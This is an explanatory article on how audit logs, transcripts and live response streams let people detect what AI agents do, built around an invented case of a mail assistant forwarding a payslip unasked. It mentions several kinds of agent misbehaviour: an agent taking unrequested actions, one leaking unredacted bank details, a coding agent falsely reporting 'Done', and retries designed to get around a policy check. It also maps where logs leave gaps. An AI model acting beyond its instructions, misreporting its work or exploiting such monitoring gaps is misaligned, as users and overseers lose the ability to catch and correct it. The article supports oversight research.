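# Audit logs and user-visible response streams as checks on what AI agents do

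## What an agent run leaves behind and who can see it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, usually over many steps. An agent can open a mailbox, read a message and send a reply, rather than just suggest one as a chatbot would. Agents also edit files, run commands, fill in web forms and update business records. Much of their appeal is that the user does not approve every step, but this also allows unnoticed actions, which are actions the user did not ask for or approve and does not know about when they happen.

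Two kinds of record can reveal such an action. An audit log is a time-ordered record of actions, stored so that someone can check them later. A response stream is the text and action notices that the user sees while the agent works, including the agent's final report. Their usefulness depends on whether they are accurate and whether someone reads them in time.

### From a request to an effect

A language model only produces output. As Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains, the model emits a request, such as a tool call, and the program around it, called the harness, executes it. The harness also runs the model and usually writes the record of the run.

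Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message and asks for no more tools. One request from the user can set off hundreds of calls before that. (Bolin also uses "agent" for the harness itself. The two are worth keeping apart, because the model only asks, while the harness acts and keeps the record.)

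Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the unread mail and draft a reply to a landlord. One unread message is from a broker who wants a recent payslip. The agent completes both tasks. It also finds the payslip attached to an older message and forwards it to the broker, although the user did not ask it to.

To forward the email, the model writes a few lines of structured text containing the name of a tool, such as `forward_message`, and its arguments, here the identifier of the old message and the broker's address. The harness applies whatever permission rules the user or an employer has set, then passes the request to the mail provider along with the user's access credential. The provider sends the payslip, and nothing later in the run will bring it back. The provider then returns a confirmation, the harness adds it to the prompt under the same call identifier as the request, and the model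 carries on with the landlord.

The case is invented but plausible. In one test from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers planted sensitive details, such as bank account information, in the routine mail of an agent's owner. When someone other than the owner asked for the messages, the agent provided the text without redacting those details.

### One run, five records

The landlord run leaves traces in five places.

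| Record | What it holds about the payslip | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing report | Nothing. It gives the summary and mentions the draft to the landlord | The user |
| Response stream | A short notice that a mail tool ran, among a dozen similar ones, if the product displays tool calls at all | The user, while watching |
| Harness's transcript | The whole call: tool, old message, broker's address, confirmation | Whoever controls the computer or service that stores it |
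| Mail provider's log | A send event with the time, recipient, attachment name and sending app | An administrator of the organisation's mail |
| Model provider's stored copy | The prompts, replies and tool calls that passed through the provider's servers | The provider, and depending on the account, the user or the customer's compliance staff |

A transcript is the full record of one run: instructions, model text, tool calls and tool outputs. It starts from the same material as the response stream. Codex receives a sequence of events from OpenAI's servers, prints some of them on the screen and appends others to the input for the next model call. Developers therefore decide what reaches the screen, and products differ a lot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten gave detailed action traces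 along with the model's reasoning text, which it writes before it acts or answers. Six showed a summary of the reasoning and no detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit. Even a transcript can be incomplete, since Codex holds the reasoning as a short summary next to an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers decrypt.

The mail provider also keeps a log. Google's *Gmail log events* lists what an administrator can search, including the type of event, the date, the recipient, the attachment's name, the app that acted and a true-or-false field headed "By an agent". An administrator with a reason to look could find the payslip in a minute or two. But the search needs a special administrator privilege, and a tenant with a private account has only the Sent folder to go on. The log also doesn't always mark an agent's actions. Google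 does not support the agent field in message delivery events, and according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log an agent's call in the same way as an action by the user in person, so such a log would show that the tenant sent the payslip. For reading mail rather than sending it, Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced a new event for message content that its AI model Gemini accesses, after customers had asked for more detail.

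Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes the model provider's copy in unusually exact terms. Compliance staff at a business customer can retrieve the user's prompts, the replies of Anthropic's model Claude, and the tool calls with their results. Anthropic keeps sessions from users' own machines for six years by default. The copy leaves out the reasoning text and the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. It replaces images and PDFs with placeholders and cuts long tool inputs and results at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more. A reviewer would find the forward and the broker's address, but not the payslip if it was a PDF. Anthropic rebuilds these transcripts from the requests that reach its servers, and warns that they do not show "what occurred on the device". If a customer has a zero-retention arrangement, sessions from users' own machines cannot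 be retrieved.

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* explains that this interface also covered ordinary chats before an extension added the company's office agent and coding agent. OpenAI's terms for consumers, described in *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, are simpler. A chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then erases it within 30 days, with some exceptions.

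A record's name doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes a business product that covers sign-ins, invitations, uploaded files and the creation or deletion of conversations. It exports identifiers but no chat content. Only an organisation's owners can export the data, and only for the past 180 days. For the landlord run, it would show at most that a conversation began.

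Outsiders are in the worst position to trace an agent's actions to their source. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the evidence as split between two parties. A service that an agent has harmed can see the actions and the accounts they came from, but not which model provider, session or customer was behind them. The provider has logs tied to customer accounts, but can't efficiently use an outside complaint to find the right session among the many running at once.

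### What one log entry holds

Someone who was not there when the payslip went out would want seven things from the log entry: time, agent identity, user, tool, arguments, result and approval. One real log that supplies them comes from Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates faults in cloud systems. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* documents nine event types: tool calls, model calls, Azure commands, chat replies, session starts and ends, routing decisions, handoffs between agents, incident progress, and user approvals and rejections.

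| Field | For the forwarded payslip | In Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07, with the date | `LogTimestamp` |
| Agent identity | The mail assistant | `gen_ai.agent.id`, plus `SubAgentName` on tool calls |
| User | The tenant | No field common to all events; `ThreadId` leads to the conversation |
| Tool | `forward_message` | `ToolName` |
| Arguments | The old message, the broker's address | `ToolInput` |
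| Result | Sent | `ToolOutput` |
| Approval | None | A separate `ApprovalDecision` event |

Each tool call produces two entries, one at the start and one at the end, with the same call identifier. A start entry without an end entry suggests that the call broke off or that the log has a gap. A trace identifier links everything that followed from one request, so a reader can trace the path from the tenant's instruction to the forward without guessing.

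Other lists include different fields. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends recording a timestamp, identifiers for the trace, agent and session, the type of operation, the outcome and the "decision rationale". If the model writes the rationale, that field is narration, meaning the agent's own account of its actions, rather than a record of them. The guide has no separate field for the user or for approval. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which covers the events that an organisation can export from Cowork, the company's office agent, has both. Each event includes the user's email address, and each tool result shows whether a configuration setting, a hook (an automatic script) or the user decided whether to allow the call.

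According to Anthropic's documentation for current versions of Cowork, these exports contain only metadata unless the customer turns on content capture. An employer that kept the default would see that a tool ran and succeeded, but not the broker's address.

### Before the event and after it

A preventive security control stops an action before it takes effect. For example, a credential may allow an agent to save drafts but not send mail, or a prompt may name the broker and wait for the user's answer. A detective control reveals an action while it is happening or afterward. Examples are a log that somebody reviews and an alarm that goes off when payroll documents leave the company.

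The same mechanism can be preventive or detective. A response stream is normally detective, but it is preventive when a user reads that the agent is about to forward the payslip and stops it in time. An approval step is meant to be preventive, but it can come too late to prevent anything. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint which appears after a message has gone out "records consent too late". They reviewed 63 research papers, product documents and similar public sources on agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6 and means of recovery in 2. The sample is hand-picked, and it measures what people publish rather than what they have built. Still, it suggests that people who write about agents explain how to record an action far more readily than where a person could have stopped it.

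### Three ways an action goes unnoticed

The simplest reason a user might miss the payslip is that the product never showed it. This happens easily with sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a job. Anthropic says that a sub-agent's intermediate tool calls stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message goes back to the agent that started it. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, sub-agents start in the background by default. When one finishes successfully, Claude Code immediately removes its row from the screen and shows a hint for 30 seconds on where to find it. The transcript stays in a separate file on the user's machine, for 30 days by default. Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, up to three layers down. If the mail assistant had worked this way and delegated the unread messages, the record of the forward would be in one of those files, while the user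 read the main agent's summary of the sub-agent's summary. Permission requests still reach the main session, so a preventive control can work even when the response stream omits the sub-agent's actions, provided that a rule requires permission to forward mail.

Scheduled runs may happen while the user is asleep. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* includes summaries of the past day's email among the common uses. These tasks normally run on remote computers, even when the user's own machine is off, and the user looks at the results afterwards. In business software, a new email or a changed database entry can start the agent with no person involved. Staufer and colleagues found this in six of the 30 products they studied. Such runs may leave a good transcript, but nobody watches the response stream.

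In other cases the notice was on the screen but the user did not read it, perhaps because they had stepped away. In a run of several hundred tool calls, the one that matters also looks much like the rest, and a display that helps a developer find a bug can be useless to a tenant who wants to know what was sent from their mailbox. Shi and DiFranzo argue that one trace rarely serves everyone, because developers need the detailed sequence while users need a clear account of the consequential actions and of what they can still change. But a short account can leave out the decisive step, in which case the product does not show the user that action at all.

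Finally, the agent may describe the action wrongly. It might have told the tenant in its closing report that the payslip was in a draft, ready to send, which would have misled even a careful reader. In one real case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". It had pushed them to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes) it was supposed to update followed a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user could have found the error by looking at the pull request, but not by reading the report more closely.

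## The case for records that can be checked afterwards

Because an agent's own report can be wrong, some researchers and standards writers want developers to build agents so that a separate record of their actions always exists. Someone who was not there could then use the record to establish what happened, whether any rule was broken and who was responsible.

### Visibility into agents in use

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of this view in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They use "visibility" to mean information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how. They argue that agents act without a person overseeing each step, so an agent can take several consequential steps before anyone notices. Testing before release doesn't solve this, because users later connect the agent to new tools, retrain it or give it instructions that the developer never tried. The information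 therefore has to come from agents in use. They compare agents to people who act on behalf of others. Employers review their staff, shareholders rely on audits, and citizens can request government records.

The paper assesses three measures. The first, an agent identifier, marks a request or other output as coming from an AI agent, and can point to one particular agent. In a request to a bank, the identifier could be a simple header linked to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent may use, its user and its developer. If the tenant's mail assistant had carried an identifier, the mail provider could have recorded that software forwarded the payslip and whose software it was.

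Real-time monitoring automatically checks activity as it happens and can flag or stop it. It doesn't require a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a chat filter that deletes a harmful message without keeping the conversation. But a monitor can only catch problems that are recognisable at that moment, so it works best for clear rules, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use.

Activity logs are audit logs that the company running the agent, or the services the agent calls, would keep. Investigators can use them to trace a harm to its source, and researchers can use them to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has written a rule for yet. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that a company tells to keep finding and hiring the best people. The agent screens CVs, conducts interviews, decides whom to hire and then rates the people it hired. Any single rejection may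 look fine, and a bias may become clear only when someone compares many decisions, perhaps across many companies and after several years. Some harms can't be recognised when the action takes place, which seems to be the best reason to keep logs even where live monitoring works well.

Chan and colleagues want more research into the drawbacks of these measures, mainly for privacy and the balance of power, and stop short of recommending immediate adoption. They also warn that visibility alone is not enough, because the people an agent harms may know exactly what it did and still have no power to change anything.

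### What an audit has to establish

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, turn the general wish for records into something testable. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether policy was followed, and who or what was responsible.

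Accountability, auditability and auditing are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence and judging them. A company can arrange an audit after an incident, but the system must already have been keeping the evidence the audit needs.

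The paper's main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This nearly follows from the paper's definitions, and it is narrower than it sounds. A court could make a company pay for whatever its agent did without anyone reconstructing the run. But it would be hard to tell from the judgment whether the agent ignored an instruction, the user gave a careless one, or a tool malfunctioned, and each of these needs a different fix.

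On this account, a defensible audit ends in a verdict with five parts, $V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$. Each part has two measures, roughly one for whether the evidence exists and one for how good it is.

| Part of the verdict | What the auditor must settle | Measures | In the payslip case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, $s$ | What happened | Action coverage, record fidelity | The forward, with the old message, the address and the result |
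| Context, $c$ | What surrounded it | Phase coverage, gap burden | Whether the harness had blocked an earlier attempt |
| Compliance, $\nu$ | Whether it kept to the rule | Share of rules decidable, detection latency | Whether the agent was allowed to send |
| Responsibility, $r$ | Who or what was behind it | Attribution completeness, chain depth | The tenant, the main agent, any sub-agent, the mail tool |
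| Integrity, $\sigma$ | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Integrity strength, verification cost | Whether someone could have edited the entry unnoticed |

Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. For each recorded action, the record keeps some share of the fields needed to reconstruct it, and record fidelity is the average of those shares. A log that notes every tool call but leaves out the arguments and results can score 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity. Suppose an agent forwards a message, and reconstructing that action takes four fields: the tool, the message, the recipient and the result. A metadata-only export, like the default one from Anthropic's office agent, might keep only the tool and the result. The action would count fully toward coverage, but its entry would have a fidelity of 0.5.

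The two measures of context also detect different faults. Phase coverage is the share of a run's phases, such as an approval or a retry, that an auditor can identify from the record. Gap burden is the total length of the missing phases. If nine phases out of ten are on record, coverage is the same whether the missing phase is one step long or a thousand, but gap burden is not. In the company's case, the log might show a query and a sent email, but omit that a policy check blocked the first version, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who saw only the query and the email couldn't tell an ordinary email from a retry designed to get around the check.

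Responsibility usually forms a chain from the tool back through the agents to the person who set the task. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which the whole chain can be recovered, and chain depth is the average length of the recoverable part. In the payslip case, a chain of delegation would omit the broker, who gave the agent no authority but whose message prompted the forward. Nian and colleagues allow for something like this by replacing the chain with a graph of which outputs influenced which actions when several components jointly produce an outcome.

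Integrity strength has four levels, from entries that anyone can alter without detection to digitally signed entries that an outsider can verify. The other four parts depend on integrity, because even a complete and detailed log is of little use to an auditor if the suspected party could have rewritten it.

A run counts as auditable if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds chosen for the deployment. Nian and colleagues give no values for these thresholds, which they expect to depend on the risks and the law in each setting. Detection latency is one of the three measures without a threshold, so a system can pass the test even if detection is slow. Latency runs from the violation to the earliest time at which the violation is *determinable* from the record, whether or not anyone looks, so the framework measures the quality of the evidence but not whether it reaches anybody. With a good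 log, the latency for the payslip could be a few seconds, although the tenant might not learn about the forward until the following spring.

Nian and colleagues argue that today's agents fall short of this standard, calling the public default "audit-blind", but their main evidence is indirect. Their own scanning tool found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical, in six prominent open-source agent projects. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They reason that a project with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but unchecked input is a different defect from a missing log field. The count also calls for some caution, because when they scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

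Nian and colleagues' comparison of earlier work supports the claim more directly. None of the approaches they reviewed covered all five parts of the verdict, and only two protected records against unnoticed changes. They acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

### When one field is missing

The framework's treatment of compliance has the clearest consequences for people who design logs. Nian and colleagues restrict compliance to structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. One of their examples is a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. A program that checks such a rule against a record can find that the agent complied, that the agent violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable from that record, which they write as $\bot$.

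Let $\pi$ be the rule, $F_\pi$ the set of fields needed to decide it, and $S_\pi$ the steps of the run whose records could contribute to the decision. If $S_\pi$ is not empty, and the same field in $F_\pi$ is missing from the record of every step in $S_\pi$, then the result is $\bot$. This is because deciding the rule requires every field in $F_\pi$, and the records of those steps, even combined, lack at least one.

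Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, but it is useful for what it implies about the quantity of logging, as the payslip example shows. Suppose the tenant's employer provides the mail assistant and requires approval before it sends mail. The log records the time, agent identity, user, tool, arguments and result of every call, but the developer never included a field for approval. An auditor finds the entry for 09:14:07, which shows that `forward_message` ran successfully with the broker's address.

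The harness may have shown the tenant a request at 09:13 and the tenant clicked "yes". It may never have shown one, or the tenant may have clicked "no" and a bug let the call through. All three histories leave exactly the same entry, so the auditor can't tell which one happened, and more entries in the same format wouldn't help. A record is supposed to settle disputes like this one, in which the tenant says that no request ever appeared and the developer says that the software always shows one.

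If the field had existed and contained "none", the result would have been a violation. But this only works if the harness reliably records every approval a user gives. Some systems, such as Microsoft's Azure agent, record approvals as separate events, so a missing event could mean either that nobody approved the call or that the approval wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues notice the same problem in their measure of phase coverage and suggest that solving it may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

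The fields a log needs depend on the rules it will be used to check. The default export from Anthropic's office agent records approvals, so an auditor could tell whether the agent followed the rule about approval, as long as the tool's name makes clear that it sends mail. But the export omits the recipient, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent broke a rule against sending pay documents to outside addresses. Developers should therefore list the rules first, then choose the fields needed to check them.

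The tenant probably cares most about the rule that the assistant should not share more than the task requires, but no extra field would let a program decide whether the assistant followed it. Nian and colleagues leave such rules, which depend on meaning, to future work. A person can still read a detailed transcript and judge, but that takes time, and two readers may disagree.

Nian and colleagues argue that the dashboards engineers already use to trace their agents have the gap just described if they show prompts and tool names but no approvals. They say records are needed even if blocking bad actions matters more, because permitted actions still need a trace, and so does a person's decision to override a block. Blocking and recording can also be done together. In their own test, a gate that checked each call and wrote a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

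They also consider the view that better-behaved models will make audits less important, but argue that many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals rather than from the model. This seems right, though a model that rarely did anything unwanted would surely reduce the number of audits needed. People would still need records to show that the model was so well behaved.

### Who is asking for such records

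Oversight of agents is now on the international research agenda. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, updates the previous year's list of research problems to reflect the spread of autonomous agents. A companion report covers managing the risks of developing and deploying these agents, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). The consensus sets out research priorities and does not require companies to build anything.

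*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a much more concrete proposal, submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Its stated purpose is to let an auditor prove afterwards what happened, and it does not cover live enforcement.

In one paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents made the mistake, but perhaps none of the three companies has a complete record of what happened. Nian and colleagues list how to combine partial records from several parties as an open question.

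Kühlewind and Birkholz would have each party record its own part. A shared identifier travels with every request, so an auditor can join the pieces later. They propose four types of record:

- Interaction records contain what passes between user and agent, including prompts, approvals and refusals.
- Action records contain tool and service calls, captured where the call takes effect.
- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
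- Authorization transition records show each change in what an agent is permitted to do.

In the sample authorization transition record, an agent that could only read a calendar gains permission to write to it. The entry contains the permissions before and after, the time, the user's identity and the trigger, which is the user's approval. A record like this would supply the field missing from the payslip log. But if the tenant had given the assistant general permission to send mail a month earlier, the record would show that the forward was authorised, even though the tenant never approved that particular message. An auditor checking whether the tenant had approved it would have to look for an approval in the interaction records.

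The design assumes that the agent is not trustworthy, so it keeps the main store of records separate from the agent. According to the paper, an agent that records itself can produce useful data but can't give an outsider proof that will stand up in a dispute. The paper also acknowledges that the design has no remedy for a service that refuses to record what happened on its side, or for operators who all collude.

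The proposal has no official standing so far. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), supporters from Ericsson, Microsoft and elsewhere asked the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, but the two authors published a revised draft in September. By then, a different company had a rival proposal. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a fixed log format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a trust level. Sharif presents the format as a way to meet the European Union's AI Act requirements.

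Of these sources, only the Act imposes legal duties. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's official text, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring after the product is on the market, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

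For every other high-risk system, the article names no fields. A provider could log every tool call and believe in good faith that this was enough, and an auditor could still be unable to tell whether the rule about approval was followed. Approvals are arguably "relevant" events under the article, and a regulator may well agree. Technical standards could settle the matter, but they are late. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU gave their delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

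The European Union's *Article 19* requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the party's control. Some current defaults would be too short, such as Claude Code's 30 days for sub-agent transcripts. A company that used Claude Code as part of a high-risk system, and had no other copy of those logs, would have to change the setting.

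None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The full high-risk regime no longer covers machinery, but the Commission must carry the logging requirements over into the separate machinery rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

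An ordinary mail assistant does not appear to be in any of these groups, so the Act would give the tenant no right to a log of what happened to the payslip. That would probably change if an employer used the same assistant to screen job applications. The boundary is still uncertain. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft when the amendments appeared.

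### What a full log exposes

A transcript that shows the forwarded payslip also contains the other messages the agent opened while looking for it. These might include a letter from a clinic or a friend's account of a divorce. Whoever stores the transcript has a copy of part of the tenant's mailbox, which the people who wrote to the tenant never agreed to.

The main objection to thorough records is that governments, or the companies that run the agents, could use them for surveillance. The people who call for records raise this objection themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over a large share of what people do, information about the agents is practically information about their users. It may even be easier to collect, because a few companies run the agents and all the activity passes through them.

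Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the identifier that lets an auditor link records from several services also lets others link a person's activities across those services. Removing the records' content doesn't fully solve this, because an entry's existence still shows that something happened at a certain time. An earlier version of their draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), notes that people already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and scout systems before attacking them.

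Monitoring agents raises concerns about power as well as privacy. Some users run agents on their own or rented computers, where no agent company keeps a log. To monitor these agents, Chan and colleagues consider asking the firms that rent out computing power to check on large deployments, or having banks and websites turn away agents without an approved identifier. But a few firms dominate the market for computing power, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. And if useful services accepted only approved agents, people would have to use the approved companies even if those companies logged far more than they needed to.

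Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for dangerous tools or business use. They also suggest a free, independent certifier similar to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites. These ideas would limit the pressure on ordinary users, but would also leave the people most likely to misuse an agent outside the system. Chan and colleagues admit that voluntary standards have this problem.

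The usual ways to protect sensitive content in existing logs are to remove it, limit who can read it or delete it early. Each makes later investigations harder.

Of the replies, redaction conflicts most directly with the proposition about missing fields. If the harness replaces the broker's address with a placeholder, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the agent broke a rule against sending pay documents outside the company. A designer could avoid this by keeping a label such as "outside address". Nian and colleagues recommend this sort of solution when they call for selective recording and log formats built around specific policies. But it requires the designer to know in advance which questions an investigator will ask, and Chan and colleagues want logs partly to discover problems that nobody foresaw. An investigator can't recover a field that nobody recorded and that left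 no other trace. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not established which privacy techniques would leave a log detailed enough for an audit.

Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer to put only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, in the shared log and to keep the content elsewhere under tighter control. An investigator who obtains the content can then use the hash to check that it is the original. If someone has deleted the content, the investigator can't recover it from the hash.

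Of the available replies, limiting access to the records appears to give up the least evidence, because the records themselves stay intact. Chan and colleagues distinguish between how much detail a reader gets (summary statistics, records without names, or records with names) and how many records the reader can open. A regulator might see only totals, and have to show a compelling need before opening one person's log. But investigators may then have to justify a request before they have seen the evidence that would justify it. Ordinary access rules also let the company that stores the logs read everything, so they do little about the concentration of power. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future standards to support encrypting the content so that only a chosen auditor can read it, which would help with that problem, provided the auditor is independent of the company.

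Deleting logs early is the simplest protection and the hardest to reverse. Chan and colleagues describe cloud companies that promised some business customers not to keep logs and relied on live monitoring for abuse instead. Under its version of the promise, Google still kept them for 72 hours. That may be long enough to investigate an alarm, but it is far too short to reveal the hiring agent's bias, which takes years to show. A log that a company keeps for six months is useful only if somebody becomes suspicious within that time. A tenant who first hears about the payslip in the seventh month, when a stranger applies for a loan in their name, may find that the company has already lawfully deleted the entry.

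## The case for letting the user watch

If the tenant had been watching when the agent forwarded the payslip, they would have known at once that they hadn't asked it to, and would not have needed a log seven months later. The main argument for response streams is that the user is best placed to oversee the agent, because only the user knows what the request meant.

Two tenants might give their mail assistants the same instructions and receive the same message from the same broker. One has worked with the broker for weeks and would be glad that the assistant sent the payslip, while the other has never heard of the broker. The two logs would match in every relevant field, so an auditor could not tell which email was wanted, but each tenant could tell in about a second whether they wanted theirs sent. Nian and colleagues excluded rules that depend on meaning from their compliance test, and whether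 the user wanted an action is perhaps the most important question of that kind.

Letting the user watch is a more limited check than it first seems. Users know what they wanted, but may not know what an action does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Codex users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. Users also don't speak for everyone an agent affects. A tenant who had asked an agent to send a forged payslip, for example, would not object to seeing it sent.

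People also give instructions before they know what they want. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, advises against vague prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." A tenant who wrote that would probably not have considered whether the agent should forward payslips until they saw it happen on the screen. Watching may be most useful in such cases, because the user could not have written a rule in advance.

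### What each form of stream leaves out

In the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use "auditability" for whether someone can reconstruct an agent's actions and "legibility" for whether people can understand them. A response stream has to be legible to a user who is probably not an engineer and is reading quickly. The stream can take at least six forms, which products often combine.

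| Form | What the tenant might see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tool calls | `forward_message`, an identifier for the old message, the broker's address | The word "payslip", and the reason for the forward |
| Plain-language notices | "Forwarded a message" | The recipient and the attachment, unless the developer includes them |
| Screenshots or a live screen | The mail page as the agent clicks "Forward" | Anything the agent does through a direct connection to the mail service, without opening a page |
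| A visible plan | Read the unread mail, summarise it, draft a reply to the landlord | Steps that the agent adds along the way, including the forward |
| A reasoning summary | "The broker needs a recent payslip" | Details lost in the summary, and whether the agent went on to act |
| A closing report | The summary of the mail and a mention of the draft | Any action the agent doesn't mention |

The reasoning summary could give the tenant the earliest warning of the forward, since the reasoning comes before the tool call. But the summary is narration and may not match what the agent does. A plain-language notice is a short record of the action if the harness fills in a fixed sentence from the tool call, but it is also narration if the model writes it.

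Showing a plan beside the tool calls would be more useful than showing either alone. The tenant's plan has three steps, none of which involves sending anything, so a call to `forward_message` would stand out. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar proposal, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines a summary of the plan with each tool's inputs and outputs and indicators of whether the agent complied with policy.

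Even a live view has gaps. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, which explains how Codex operates desktop programs, warns that changes Codex makes in them may not appear in the review pane until the program saves them to disk and the project tracks them. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the final screenshot of a finished task is occasionally blank. Some gaps are deliberate. ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled its browser, to avoid capturing passwords.

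Users can also see more than the official log records. ChatGPT agent kept its screenshots and browsing history in the user's conversation until the user deleted them. The compliance logs OpenAI offered employers included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions. An employee could therefore review the pages the agent had visited, but an auditor using only those logs could not.

### Why a stream needs a stop button

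Without a stop button, the tenant could see in the stream that the agent was sending documents to strangers but could not prevent it from sending more. The stream would still be useful, because the tenant could ask the broker to delete the payslip that same morning, though the agent would still be running.

Bengio and colleagues define "interruptibility" as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent can't tamper with. They want developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. Otherwise the model would in effect decide whether to obey them. As an example, they cite Huawei's security policy for its HarmonyOS operating system, which forbids agents from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a program.

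Being able to redirect an agent matters because a user who would lose an hour of work by stopping it has a reason to wait and hope it corrects itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the user could interrupt with new instructions without losing progress, ask for a summary, or stop the task and keep the partial results. Bengio and colleagues report that Claude Code also lets people redirect it during a task.

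How much a stop button helps depends on the time between the notice and the effect. The mail provider could send the payslip within a second of the call, before even an attentive tenant could react. To prevent that, the harness would have to wait for an answer before sending, which is a preventive control. A stop button works better on actions that take longer. If the agent had started to forward fifty documents, the tenant could have stopped it after the first few.

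Bengio and colleagues point to Google Cloud's idea of an "undo stack" for actions that have already taken effect. It groups an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. This would work for renamed files or calendar entries, but it could not retrieve a payslip from the broker's inbox.

### What current products show

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one of the clearest designs, in which Google's agent works in a browser tab and lists each step in a work log as it goes. The user can pause it, take over or stop the task at any time. The design builds on Google's agent security principles and doesn't rely on the user to catch everything. The agent asks for confirmation before it opens certain banking or medical sites, which Chrome checks against a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before purchases, messages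 and other consequential actions, it "will try to pause" to ask for permission or have the user do the last step. Sending the payslip would fall into this group, so the protection would depend partly on software recognising that the action is consequential.

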